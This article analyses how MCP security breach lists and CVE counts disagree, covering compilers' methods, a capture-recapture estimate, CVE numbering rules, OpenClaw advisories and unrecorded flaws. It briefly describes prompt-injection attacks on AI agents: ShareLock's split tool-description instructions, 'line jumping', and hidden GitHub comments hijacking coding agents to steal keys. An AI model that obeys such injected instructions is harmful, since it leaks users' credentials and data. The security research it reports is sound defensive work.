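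A reader can usually get from these rows to the original source in one more step. Maheshwar links to Invariant Labs for the GitHub attack and to GitGuardian for Smithery. For Postmark, however, Maheshwar links to IT Pro, a news site, so a reader who starts from Zealynx's row must go through two retellings to reach whoever examined the package.

All nine of Maheshwar's entries also appear in Zealynx's table. Zealynx's row for the Asana bug cites Maheshwar, so it doesn't independently confirm Maheshwar's entry. If Maheshwar had misread UpGuard's report, Zealynx would have repeated the mistake.

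Three accounts give the same wrong month for the two Filesystem flaws, which suggests a common source. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's public copy of the vulnerability data, dates the publication of one of them to 2 July 2025. Maheshwar puts both in August, as do Zealynx's index and Pico's *MCP Security Vulnerabilities in 2026*, whose timeline follows Maheshwar's order. Yet Zealynx's *EscapeRoute Explained*, a longer article on the two flaws, correctly gives July.

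Zealynx may have copied the August date from Maheshwar, but both cite Cymulate's report for these flaws and could have taken the date from there. Either way, their agreement would come from one source.

Retelling an incident can change its substance as well as its date. Maheshwar wrote that Invariant Labs "demonstrated" how a malicious server could take a user's WhatsApp history. Dumbris (2026), in *The MCP Breach Timeline*, credits AuthZed but describes a server that "exfiltrated hundreds of WhatsApp messages", without mentioning researchers. Maheshwar's entries cover seven months, from April to October 2025, but Dumbris gives the span as ten.

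Numbers also change when repeated. Maheshwar reported more than 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote without specifying a period. Patch Day Alert's *50 CVEs in 18 months is not a growing pain* gives the figure as more than 437,000 a week. The "50 CVEs" in its headline began as the total of another list, the Vulnerable MCP Project, which the article describes as cataloguing "over 50 known vulnerabilities". Some of those have no CVE number. *mcp-security-workshop* links to the project's entries for demonstrations such as "line jumping", in which a malicious server influences a model before it has used any of the server's tools.

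### Four lists and their totals

The Vulnerable MCP Project collects documented security problems in MCP software. Crosley reports in *MCP Servers Are the New Attack Surface* that the index had 50 entries from 32 researchers in spring 2026, with 13 rated critical, 32 high and five medium. Crosley also gives counts for seven categories, such as prompt injection and credential theft, which add up to 65. An entry can evidently have more than one category, so adding the category counts overstates the number of entries by 15.

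PolicyLayer calls its *MCP Incidents* a live database of security incidents. A copy from October 2026 has 24 entries, the latest from 26 June. One entry is ShareLock, an attack described in an academic paper. It hides a malicious instruction by splitting it among the descriptions of several tools. PolicyLayer labels two of the 24 entries "in the wild", a label that Zealynx's table doesn't have. These two are a flaw in the AI gateway LiteLLM and the nginx-ui flaw that is row 15 of Zealynx's index.

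| List | Period of entries | Total | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwar (AuthZed) | Apr–Oct 2025 | 9 | "Major" breaches and security failures; no detailed rule |
| Zealynx | Apr 2025–Apr 2026 | 16 | Publicly disclosed MCP problems; proofs of concept nominally excluded |
| PolicyLayer | May 2025–Jun 2026 | 24 | Security incidents affecting MCP software, including academic attacks |
| Vulnerable MCP Project | To spring 2026 | 50 | Documented flaws and demonstrations, with or without a CVE |

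Different periods explain only part of the difference in counts. For January to April 2026, which both lists cover, PolicyLayer has 13 entries and Zealynx has four. Some of the extra entries might not meet Zealynx's rule, such as a flaw in Cursor that is not clearly specific to MCP. Others appear to meet it easily, including two flaws in Microsoft's Azure MCP server and one in the official MCP kit for TypeScript. Zealynx says it reviews its index weekly, but in June the index had no entries from May, while PolicyLayer has five for that month.

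Another part of the difference between the indices comes from how they group incidents. In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported that the official MCP SDKs could pass configuration settings straight into commands, a design that Anthropic declined to change. Zealynx lists this as one row with nine CVE numbers. PolicyLayer splits it into three entries, one for the SDKs, one for the code editor Windsurf, and one for two other products, Flowise and Upsonic.

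Four of Zealynx's rows therefore correspond to six of PolicyLayer's entries. The two lists have 40 items in total, but merging the shared events leaves 34 under Zealynx's grouping or 36 under PolicyLayer's. PolicyLayer and Maheshwar share only the GitHub demonstration, largely because all but one of PolicyLayer's entries date from 2026.

Matching entries requires reading them, because CVE numbers are not always reliable. Zealynx and Maheshwar use CVE-2025-49596 for MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers. PolicyLayer attaches the same number to OX Security's report on the SDKs. MCP Manager uses it correctly for MCP Inspector, but also puts the number and the tool's name in the heading of its Smithery entry. Removing duplicates by number would delete Smithery from that list.

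### What the compilers sell and what they supply

Most of these lists are also advertisements. Zealynx invites readers of its index to buy an MCP security audit. PolicyLayer names, in each entry, the policy controls that would have prevented or contained the problem, and MCP Manager recommends a gateway in nine of its 12 entries. Dumbris, writing on the website of the product MCPProxy, sorts Maheshwar's nine entries into five patterns and offers an MCPProxy feature in response to each.

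A compiler with something to sell gains from a longer list and from problems that its product would solve. PolicyLayer has little reason to look for incidents that no policy control could have stopped. Another motive is to attract traffic. In a passage on why "search and AI systems should care", Zealynx explains that it structured its *AI Security & Hacks Library*, a second list with 12 incidents, so that these systems can find the entries. The library also includes the Filesystem flaws, under the title *Anthropic Filesystem MCP EscapeRoute path-bypass flaws*, as a "confirmed" incident of August 2025. It omits the two CVE numbers, although the firm's own index gives both. A reader could easily take "confirmed" to mean that an attack took place.

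Commercial motive does not explain all of the lists' flaws. Model Context Problems, a sarcastic timeline, promotes no product, yet its ten entries omit the Postmark package and include the search company Perplexity's decision to stop using MCP, which was not a security event. Vendors also do not always choose the more frightening version. MCP Manager, which sells gateways, notes that nobody had reported malicious use of the Asana bug or the Smithery flaw.

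Commercial firms also do much of the research behind the lists. Several of Zealynx's rows depend on research by JFrog, Cymulate, Oligo Security and GitGuardian, which all sell security products. Some firms publish reference data on a scale that volunteers would struggle to maintain. Virtualization Review (2025) reported that Backslash Security had opened a searchable database of more than 7,000 MCP servers, with the high-risk ones highlighted. The company called it the first of its kind.

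Public bodies are better models for presenting such data than for covering MCP incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the organisation identifies events and warns that its data may contain "various errors and omissions". A breach index could easily carry a similar warning. But the OECD monitors AI problems in general, and five of the 16 rows in Zealynx's index have no CVE number. A developer who searched only the CVE catalogue in late 2025 would have found mcp-remote, but not the fake Postmark server.

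## Counting CVE records for an ecosystem

In the spring of 2026, writers reported nine MCP CVEs for the first quarter, 30 for a 60-day period, more than 40 for January to April, and 49 for a scan of 17,468 servers. The totals varied even though CVE records should be easier to count than breaches, since two people who disagree about a total can compare their lists by CVE number.

### Four counts from early 2026

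The count of nine comes from Dumbris's *Q1 2026 MCP CVE Roundup*, which set out to list "every known MCP CVE" published from January to March. It gives all nine CVE numbers, so readers can check it against other lists. The dataset from He and colleagues stops at the end of February and has seven records with 2026 CVE numbers. Only one of these, a flaw in the testing tool MCPJam Inspector, is on Dumbris's list. Zealynx has two more records from the same quarter, in gemini-mcp-tool and nginx-ui. Together, the three lists name 17 CVEs. Dumbris also writes that MCP had no CVEs in 2024 or 2025, although JFrog published the mcp-remote record in July 2025.

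Several articles, including AI Agent Digest's *30 CVEs in 60 Days*, repeat the figure of 30 CVEs in 60 days. *MCP Security 2026* (2026) gives "over 30" for January and February and credits the NVD and GitHub's advisories. Neither article lists the 30. The CVE numbers in the timeline of *MCP Security 2026* are all from 2025, and its worst example from the two months, a flaw with a severity score of 9.6, matches the mcp-remote flaw of July 2025. *Your MCP Server Is Probably Vulnerable* also names mcp-remote as the "worst offender" right after giving the figure for January and February.

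The figure of 30 CVEs probably came from a running list. On 24 February, *The Fourth Layer* (kai_security_ai, 2026) reported that the list had held 30 CVEs three weeks earlier: 25 in servers, three in developer tools and two in host applications, the programs that run and manage MCP servers. AI Agent Digest divides its 30 into similar layers and uses two of the same examples, MCPJam Inspector and a host application named Dive. Both articles with the 60-day figure also report that 43% of the flaws let an attacker inject commands, which matches the share of CVEs on the running list that involve functions that execute text as commands or code (13 of 30).

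The running list, however, does not support the "60 days" figure. Early February was about five weeks into the year, so either the records had arrived in less than 60 days or some dated from 2025. According to kai_security_ai, the list had grown to 33 records by 24 February, but the category counts given for it add up to 32.

Fazulyanov also counts 30 CVEs in *30 CVEs and Counting*, but over about 15 months, with roughly five in the first half of 2025, ten in the second half and 15 in early 2026. By this count, the pace in 2026 was about half what the headlines claimed. Fazulyanov gives the CVE number for only one of the 30, so readers cannot check either version.

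Pico's figure of more than 40 CVEs by April appears to add the ten that OX Security reported in April to the 30 or more from January and February. That sum leaves out March, although Zealynx dates the nginx-ui flaw to that month. One of the ten, CVE-2025-65720, has a 2025 number, so anyone counting by CVE number instead of date would put it in the previous year. OX Security's table lists CVE-2026-33224 for two products, Bisheng and Jaaz, so it has more rows than CVEs.

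Pico's breakdown of all 2026 filings is identical to the one in *MCP Security 2026*, including 43% for command injection. That share should have risen from 13 of 30 to 23 of 40, or about 58%, because all ten of the new flaws let attackers run commands.

The 49 CVEs come from a different source, a scan by Nerq, a service that scores AI agents. *The State of MCP Server Security* (Anders, 2026) describes how Nerq compared its index of 17,468 MCP servers with GitHub's advisory database. Nerq looked for known flaws in each server's own code and in the packages it depends on, directly or indirectly. A flaw in a general-purpose library therefore counts if an MCP server depends on that library, even if MCP does not appear in the CVE record. The scan also has no start date, so it includes old flaws.

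Dividing 49 by 17,468 would not give the share of servers with a flaw, because one flaw in a popular library could affect thousands of servers and still be a single CVE. Anders's counts by severity add up to 48 rather than 49, and the post does not explain the difference.

### The effect of a wide scope

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a Trend Micro report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, gives a far larger count of 2,130 "AI-related" CVEs for 2025. The team at the security firm filtered a database of 330,239 records by keyword, then had a language model check the results and sort them into eight categories.

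The largest category, graphics processors and other AI hardware, includes Nvidia's drivers and has 3,127 of the 6,086 AI-related CVEs since 2018, or 51%. These flaws matter to companies that train AI models, but many also affect people who use the same drivers for games or video editing. MCP servers account for 95 of the CVEs from 2025, less than 5% of that year's total. A record can belong to several categories, so the eight category counts add up to 8,204 rather than 6,086.

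The MCP category probably has some errors. Girnus and colleagues put 102 CVEs in it for 2018 to 2025, with 95 in 2025 and none in 2024. The other seven would date from 2023 or earlier, before the protocol existed. Unless the total mistakenly includes some records from early 2026, these seven must concern something else, and the language model did not filter them out.

*MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* reports that Arve Kjoelen, a former head of security at McAfee, analysed 99 MCP-related CVEs from 2025, close to Trend Micro's count of 95. The count by He and colleagues includes only 17 records with 2025 CVE numbers.

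| Count | Source | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Dumbris | Jan–Mar 2026 | CVEs known to the compiler, all listed |
| 30 | AI Agent Digest | "60 days" | Unlisted; probably the running list below |
| 30 | Fazulyanov | Early 2025–Feb 2026 | All MCP CVEs to date, unlisted |
| 33 | kai_security_ai | To 24 Feb 2026 | Running list of servers, tools, hosts and code editors |
| 40+ | Pico | Jan–Apr 2026 | Apparently "30+" plus OX Security's ten |
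| 49 | Anders | Any date to Mar 2026 | Flaws in MCP servers and the packages they use |
| 24 | He and colleagues | Jan 2025–Feb 2026 | CVEs left after manual filtering, all listed |
| 95 | Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | CVEs in the category of MCP servers |
| 2,130 | Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | All "AI-related" CVEs, including graphics drivers |

### From 119 search results to 24 records

He and colleagues, who work at Visa and Palo Alto Networks, document their steps better than any of the other compilers. They searched the CVE database for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" in records disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. This gave 119 results, which they reduced in four steps:

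1. They removed duplicates, along with CVE numbers that organisations had only reserved or had rejected. This left 108 records.
2. They read each record to see whether "MCP" meant the protocol. It did in 36 cases, and they dropped the other 72.
3. They dropped eight records that mentioned the protocol only in passing, which left 28.
4. They dropped four with incomplete information or an unconfirmed status, which left 24.

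Two thirds of the valid records used "MCP" in another sense, so reporting the raw number of search results would exaggerate the problem several times over.

A keyword search can also miss records. OX Security's list includes flaws in products named GPT Researcher, Agent Zero and Upsonic. A search for "MCP" finds these flaws only if whoever wrote the record mentioned the protocol, and filtering the results afterwards cannot recover records the search missed.

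To test their filtering, He and colleagues had two independent researchers review 30 of the excluded records. According to the paper, both reviewers agreed with all 30 exclusions, yet the agreement between them was 96.7%, which is 29 out of 30. The two results can't describe the same set of judgements. One reviewer may have objected to an exclusion at first and then changed their mind, but He and colleagues don't mention this.

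If the reviewers found no mistakes, that is fairly good evidence that most of the exclusions were correct. The filters excluded 84 records after deduplication. If seven of those exclusions had been wrong, a random sample of 30 would have missed all seven only about 4% of the time. But the audit did not cover the 24 records that remained, or any that the search missed.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports almost the same search as He et al., run in the same month, but it kept 35 flaws in open-source MCP servers. He et al. had only 36 records about the protocol of any kind after their second step, and only 11 of their final 24 are in servers. Stricter rules might explain part of the difference, but not why He et al.'s results lack CVE-2025-5276, a flaw in the Markdownify MCP server that could let an attacker make the server fetch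 pages from a private network. The taint-style paper uses this flaw as its main example.

### A sound driver and two false peaks

One of the 24 records is CVE-2025-68205. He and colleagues classify it as a server flaw of type "Other", and it is the only one to which they assign no root cause. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025), concerns nvhdmi-mcp, a Linux driver for sound over HDMI cables. A copy-and-paste error had swapped two functions, so the driver tried to use data it had not yet set up. The Linux project assigned the number and published the record on 16 December 2025, seven minutes after reserving it.

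One record in the dataset is for a Linux kernel driver and has nothing to do with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The dataset therefore has at most 23 MCP vulnerabilities, and at most ten of them are in servers. The researchers had named Linux kernel drivers as one of the sources of noise they were trying to remove, and the record's missing root cause was a clue that it had got through.

The dates have a more visible error. For 20 of the 24 records, the team's sources gave only a year, which its software converted to 1 January. As a result, 14 records appear in January 2025, when MCP was about two months old and few people were looking for flaws in it. The team explains this peak and advises caution about individual months.

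They then describe seven records in January 2026 as the "next clear burst", but this peak has the same cause. January 2025 has only 14 records, so at least six of the 20 without a full date must be among the seven in January 2026. The team could have avoided both peaks by using the publication times in the official records, which are precise to the millisecond in the case of the Linux driver.

### Comparing the dataset with Zealynx's index

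Zealynx's index lists 12 CVE numbers up to February 2026. Only three are among the 24, and all three come from a single row, on Anthropic's mcp-server-git.

The nine missing numbers include two of the best-known MCP flaws, CVE-2025-49596 in Anthropic's MCP Inspector and CVE-2025-6514 in mcp-remote. He and colleagues knew about both, since they call the Inspector flaw critical in their review of earlier research and cite JFrog's report on mcp-remote. They also state that their filtering retained all known high-severity MCP cases from public advisories, and that they compared the dataset with JFrog's reports. The absence of these two flaws contradicts the first statement, and it is unclear what the comparison achieved.

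The search probably never returned the nine records, since the filters are unlikely to have removed them. The title of the mcp-remote record refers to "untrusted MCP servers", which should have been enough to pass the second step. If the team had wrongly excluded all nine, a random sample of 30 exclusions would have had only about a 1% chance of missing every one.

The dataset seems to contain little or nothing from the first half of 2025, and to have sparse coverage for some time after that. Eight of the nine missing CVEs have 2025 numbers, and each is lower than any 2025 number of the same length in the dataset. The Markdownify flaw also fits this pattern. Organisations receive CVE numbers in blocks, so the order is only a rough guide to dates, but JFrog reserved its number for mcp-remote in June 2025, while the Linux project reserved the one for the sound driver in December.

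He and colleagues call their 24 records an initial snapshot and maintain a larger version of the dataset online. The number of MCP vulnerabilities by February 2026 was well above 24. Merging the dataset with Zealynx's 12 CVE numbers already gives 33, or 32 without the sound driver.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Statisticians can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later take a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

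Software engineers adopted the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this use to Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as one catch. They tried it on 13 review sessions but could not tell how accurate the estimates were, because nobody knew the true number of defects.

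For MCP, three of Zealynx's 12 CVEs are in the other list, which is a quarter. If 24 records are a quarter of the total, the total is 96:

24 × 12 / 3 = 96

This simple formula tends to give too high an answer when few items overlap. Chapman's correction adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

(24 + 1) × (12 + 1) / (3 + 1) − 1 ≈ 80

With only three matches, chance has a large effect on both estimates. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 28. The simple estimate of 96 would have been 72 with one more shared record and 144 with one fewer. All three matches are also mcp-server-git flaws from one disclosure. If those flaws count as one item, and each of Zealynx's other rows also counts as one, the lists have 22 and nine items with one match, and the simple estimate rises to 198.

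The method also assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one does not affect a record's chance of being on the other. That assumption fails here because both compilers rely on publicity and on the same companies' advisories. The flaws in mcp-server-git, for example, were in Anthropic's own software and received press coverage, which made them likely to reach both lists. Shared sources produce more matches than chance would, which makes the estimate too low. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture partly because independence fails in fuzzing, where a program feeds software many unusual inputs to make it crash.

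The estimate also assumes that every record has the same chance of getting onto a list, but research on browsers suggests that this is rarely true of vulnerabilities. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that people rediscover severe flaws in Chromium and Firefox more often than less severe ones. In the academic dataset of MCP records, 87.5% have a critical or high rating. If both MCP lists favour severe flaws, they will overlap more than two random samples would, and the estimate will again be too low because it misses many of the minor flaws.

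Unequal chances can instead make the estimate too high if the lists favour different records. The dataset from He and colleagues covers most of 2025 poorly, and eight of Zealynx's 12 CVE numbers come from the range it lacks. If Zealynx's compilers paid more attention to those months than to later ones, the lists overlap too little, which inflates the estimate. Within the range that the dataset does cover, three of Zealynx's four CVEs match, so the estimate for that range is only 32. If the overall total were 96, two thirds of MCP's CVEs would have lower numbers and would mostly have come earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Fazulyanov's account, in which half of them appeared in the first months of 2026.

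Differences in scope also push the estimate up. The lists should draw on the same set of records, but He and colleagues looked for flaws in specific MCP components, while Zealynx looked for notable disclosures. A minor flaw that Zealynx would never include adds to the 24 but cannot produce a match. The Linux driver is an extreme case. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples face a similar problem when a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that nobody will catch again. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* explains, ghosts increase the number of marked animals but not the overlap, so the population looks larger than it is. Removing the driver lowers the simple estimate from 96 to 92 and the corrected one from 80 to 77.

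Matching errors can raise or lower the estimate. The academic dataset includes CVE-2025-8943 and the index includes CVE-2025-59528, which are different flaws in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Matching by product name would add a fourth match and lower the estimate to 72. If someone compiling either list had miscopied a CVE number, a real match would be missed and the estimate would rise.

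Reading the result as the number of flaws in MCP software creates a further problem. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that this kind of estimate applies to a static codebase and may have little value if developers are adding new flaws quickly. The objection does not affect an estimate of the CVE records published by the end of February 2026, because that set is fixed. But MCP software was changing every week, and many of its flaws had no CVE record.

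The simple estimate of 96 is close to the 95 and 99 CVEs that Trend Micro and Kjoelen counted for 2025, but this is weak support for it. The estimate covers 14 months instead of 12, its errors raise and lower it by unknown amounts, and one more match would have given 72. The counts of 95 and 99 may not cover the same records either. Comparing their CVE IDs would settle that and test either count much better than capture-recapture does.

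## Who assigns identifiers, and which flaws never get one

Comparing lists by CVE number works only for flaws that have one, and it assumes that the organisations assigning the numbers (CNAs) divide flaws up the same way. The CVE Program has rules on both points, but they leave many decisions to the CNAs, and a single CNA's decisions can change a product's total severalfold.

### How many numbers a flaw gets

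Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, CNAs should give separate numbers to flaws that are "independently fixable", which broadly means that a developer could fix one without fixing the other. Two faults count as one flaw if one occurs only because of the other. The rules' example is a program that writes past the end of its allotted memory only when a number has grown too large to store correctly. A CNA that cannot tell whether two flaws are separate should assign one number.

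When flaws affect several products, those that share the faulty code share one number, and those with similar mistakes in separate code each get their own. If the CNA is unsure whether the products share code, it should assign separate numbers, which raises the count. Within a single product the default is the opposite, so uncertainty lowers the count.

Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product. Each product that uses a feature unsafely gets its own CVE identifier if developers have a safe way to use that feature, but all of them share one if there is no safe way. This rule affects the count in OX Security's report on the official MCP SDKs, which can pass configuration settings straight into commands. OX Security listed ten CVEs, but a CNA that thought nobody could use the SDKs safely would have had to assign a single identifier for the same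 set of products.

### Who may assign one

If the CNA with the first chance to assign a number declines, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public. For a public flaw, the CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or does not respond, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another CNA assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

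Finders of unpublished flaws have less leverage. If the CNA decides that there is no vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure. If the CNA accepts the vulnerability but chooses not to assign it an identifier, a finder that is itself a CNA with a suitable scope may assign one, and other finders can ask a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE.

Security firms that are CNAs can usually assign identifiers to any flaw their own researchers find or whose disclosure they coordinate, unless another CNA covers the product. Many open-source projects have no CNA of their own, so a firm with enough staff and interest can assign identifiers in bulk to flaws in those projects.

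### OpenClaw's advisories

The AI agent OpenClaw became popular early in 2026, and researchers soon reported many flaws in it. Gooding (2026) recounts in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that the project published more than 200 GitHub advisories (GHSAs) within about three weeks, most of them without a CVE number.

VulnCheck, a CNA that also sells vulnerability data, offered to handle them. It called "DIBS" on 170 OpenClaw advisories at once. CNAs use this informal signal to tell each other that they intend to examine a flaw and may number it. Caitlin Condon, VulnCheck's vice-president of research, said that clients were interested in these flaws and that the firm wanted each flaw to have a CVE number before attackers could exploit it. VulnCheck had already written to two of OpenClaw's maintainers. One did not reply, and the other answered, "GHSA's are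 fine at this stage, thanks."

MITRE refused the request. Its representative wrote that DIBS was for identifying a particular vulnerability and could not be used to claim a whole supplier, however many advisories that supplier had issued. VulnCheck conceded that a mass request was probably the wrong format. MITRE had rejected only the procedure, so CNAs could still assign identifiers to the flaws individually.

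Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer, used OpenClaw to build a tracker that compares the project's advisories with the CVE catalogue every hour. On 11 March, the *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) listed 81 published CVE records, although its heading gave the number as 11. CVE numbering authorities had published 46 of the 81 on a single day, 5 March. OpenClaw's own security page listed 255 advisories at about the same time.

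flyingpenguin's blog post *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026) provides the next detailed count. It calls OpenClaw "perhaps the worst software ever released in history", a tone that is a reason to be careful with its conclusions, but most of its figures come from public data that others can check. By June, WatchStack's commercial dashboard, *openclaw*, had more than twice as many records.

| Date in 2026 | Number | What it covers | Source |
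|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 255 | Advisories on the project's own GitHub page | Gooding |
| 11 March | 81 | Published CVE records | Gamblin's tracker |
| 6 May | 413 | Published CVE records that name OpenClaw | flyingpenguin |
| Early May | 433 | CVE records according to a live counter | flyingpenguin |
| Early May | 113 | OpenClaw advisories in GitHub's central database | flyingpenguin |
| Early May | 39 | Those of the 113 with a CVE number | flyingpenguin |
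| Mid-June | 992 | CVE records indexed by a commercial dashboard | WatchStack |

VulnCheck had assigned 376 of the 413 CVE records in the May snapshot, or 91%. GitHub had assigned 34 and MITRE three. If VulnCheck had taken the maintainer's answer as final and nobody else had stepped in, the catalogue would have had only 37 records for the same flaws, and OpenClaw would have looked about a tenth as bad in a comparison of AI agents by CVE count.

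The difference between 413 and 433 matters less. The live counter may have been a few days ahead of the snapshot, or its compiler may have searched for different terms. flyingpenguin put the higher number in the headline and used the lower one for the breakdown by CNA.

GitHub's figure of 113 counts advisories in its central Advisory Database, while the 255 that the project had published by March appeared on the project's own page, where maintainers publish them. Gamblin's tracker includes advisories from that page that have not yet reached the central database, so the smaller number probably reflects delay at GitHub rather than withdrawn advisories.

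GitHub had a large backlog of unreviewed advisories. Gooding cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found more than 213,000 in its database in April 2024. GitHub was reviewing fewer than six a day, and at that rate it would take about 95 years to clear the backlog. A Brazilian-led study from 2026 found that GitHub had reviewed only about 8% of more than 288,000 advisories. Unreviewed advisories do not trigger Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning developers about known flaws in packages they use.

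The CVE catalogue held 413 records, but only 39 of the 113 advisories in the central database had CVE numbers. Most of the 413 must therefore relate to flaws outside those 113 advisories, or to advisories that nobody had updated with their CVE numbers. At least six records, all for OpenClaw's connection to the messaging tool BlueBubbles, had no matching advisory in the database. flyingpenguin added these six to the 113 and sorted the 119 by cause. It found that most concern trust and authorisation, but the analysis covers less than a third of the CVE total, so the finding may not hold for the rest.

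OpenClaw's name changes also affect the count. The project was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and some early records still use the old names. CVE-2026-24763, for example, gives both the vendor and the product as "clawdbot". Gamblin's tracker lists six search terms needed to find every record, including the names of two software packages and of the skills registry, ClawHub.

Removing duplicate records by matching titles would also be a mistake, because it would drop a real flaw. CVE-2026-27009 and CVE-2026-27485 have the same title in the tracker, about malicious code in an assistant's name or picture. But the second is classified as a different type of flaw, one involving links between files, so somebody probably copied the wrong title.

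### One tool and 39 advisories

On 17 April OpenClaw's maintainers published 39 advisories, only 24 of which had CVE numbers. flyingpenguin attributes the batch to one person running one automated tool. (GitHub's database also has 39 advisories with CVE numbers, but this is a coincidence.)

Many of the advisories credit the same two accounts, zsxsoft and KeenSecurityLab. A third account, qclawer, appears on 20 advisories with the credit type "tool". It was created on 9 April and shows no other activity. flyingpenguin concludes that KeenSecurityLab is a placeholder and that it and zsxsoft represent a single researcher.

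The credits are good evidence that a tool helped to find those 20 flaws. They are not direct evidence about the other advisories, and the claim about a single person is a guess. Keen Security Lab is the name of a long-established research team at the Chinese company Tencent, so the account may well belong to that team.

Even if one tool found all 39 flaws, the CVE total should not change. Under the rules, flaws count separately if a developer can fix them separately, regardless of how many people found them. flyingpenguin is right that 39 advisories from one source are not 39 independent discoveries, but they may still be 39 separate flaws. They are less clear evidence that OpenClaw became less secure in April, because a researcher with the same tool might have found a similar number in another agent.

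### Whether CVE numbers are still needed

MITRE's refusal started an argument that went well beyond OpenClaw. Josh Bressers, vice-president of security at the software-security company Anchore, thought MITRE was needlessly strict with a firm that had volunteered to do the work. According to Gooding, he called it an annoying reality that many groups "disregard anything that isn't a CVE". Most companies' vulnerability scanners and patching tools identify flaws by CVE number, so a flaw with only a GHSA may never show up in them.

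Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads security research at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, asked why anyone needed a CVE number for a flaw that already had a public, documented GHSA. He wanted people to treat all sources as equal and stop relying on a central hierarchy. Leonardo Lanzi, who heads the Italian response team GARR-CERT, added that a single catalogue is a single point of failure.

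Bressers agreed that vulnerability tracking may eventually move away from CVE, and said that the more mature security teams already use other identifiers regularly. His objection was that many organisations had not yet made that change. The evidence from OpenClaw supports him on this point, since its maintainers had published their advisories but VulnCheck's customers were still asking for CVE numbers.

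Dulaunoy's proposal would create extra work for anyone counting flaws. The mcp-remote flaw already had five identifiers in different databases. If all sources had equal standing, somebody would have to match their entries before adding them up, as Gamblin's tracker does for one project. A shared number makes this matching unnecessary, but only for flaws that someone has chosen to number.

Neither system measures how many flaws remain unpatched. After researchers pointed out that readers could mistake a count of advisories for a count of unpatched flaws, Gamblin added the version in which the maintainers fixed each flaw.

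### Flaws that leave no record

Every OpenClaw flaw in these totals has at least one public entry, but many flaws in AI software have none, which is common for hosted services. A company that runs the software itself can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, without them installing anything. The Asana bug and the Smithery flaw were both in hosted services and fixed this way, and neither has a CVE number in the MCP breach lists.

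Under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs must not refuse to number a flaw solely because the product runs in the cloud or uses AI. They should, but don't have to, disclose and number a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. The company usually judges the harm itself, and if it keeps the flaw secret, nobody outside knows there is a flaw to number.

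The open-source equivalent is a silent fix, which maintainers release without announcing the flaw. Anthropic (2026) reports flaws that its models find in open-source software, and writes that some maintainers have fixed them silently. The public can see the changed code but has to work out that the change closed a security hole.

Flaws can also go unrecorded after a company has paid for the reports. The security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found that hidden instructions in GitHub comments could take over three AI coding agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* names them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The researchers stole access keys from each agent in tests, reported the flaws privately and then described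 them in a blog post.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid the researchers $100, Microsoft-owned GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. According to an article republished by ThreatCluster, Anthropic also raised its own severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and updated its security documentation. The article criticizes AI companies for often describing such flaws as "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk".

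The companies' position has some merit, because developers cannot fully fix prompt injection in current models, according to the same article, and a CVE record is most useful when it can point to a corrected version. But under the rules, CNAs are to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists. Some users in this case could also have acted on an advisory. Developers often "pin" an agent, meaning they keep using one version until they choose to change it. Guan told The Register that some users had pinned vulnerable versions and, without an advisory, "may never know they are vulnerable".

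Under the current rules, a finder in Guan's position could ask for a CVE number after publishing, and the 72-hour limit would apply. A vendor that sees no vulnerability can refuse, but a Root must then decide for itself. Vendors are sometimes willing to assign a number. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic released several patches for Claude Code and assigned CVE-2026-54316 after an August demonstration of further attacks on coding agents.

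### From 23,019 findings to 442 CVEs

Outsiders cannot count most unrecorded flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a partial exception, because the company publishes figures for several steps between finding a possible flaw and getting it an identifier.

Under Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source organisations access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws, to examine important software. Anthropic also runs its models on open-source projects and reports the results to the maintainers. Outsiders can measure only this second part. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix do not appear in Anthropic's public data.

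The hidden part may be much larger than the visible part. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws. Anthropic's open-source search had found fewer than 38,000 possible flaws by early November, so at least 91,000 of the verified ones must have come from elsewhere, presumably the partners.

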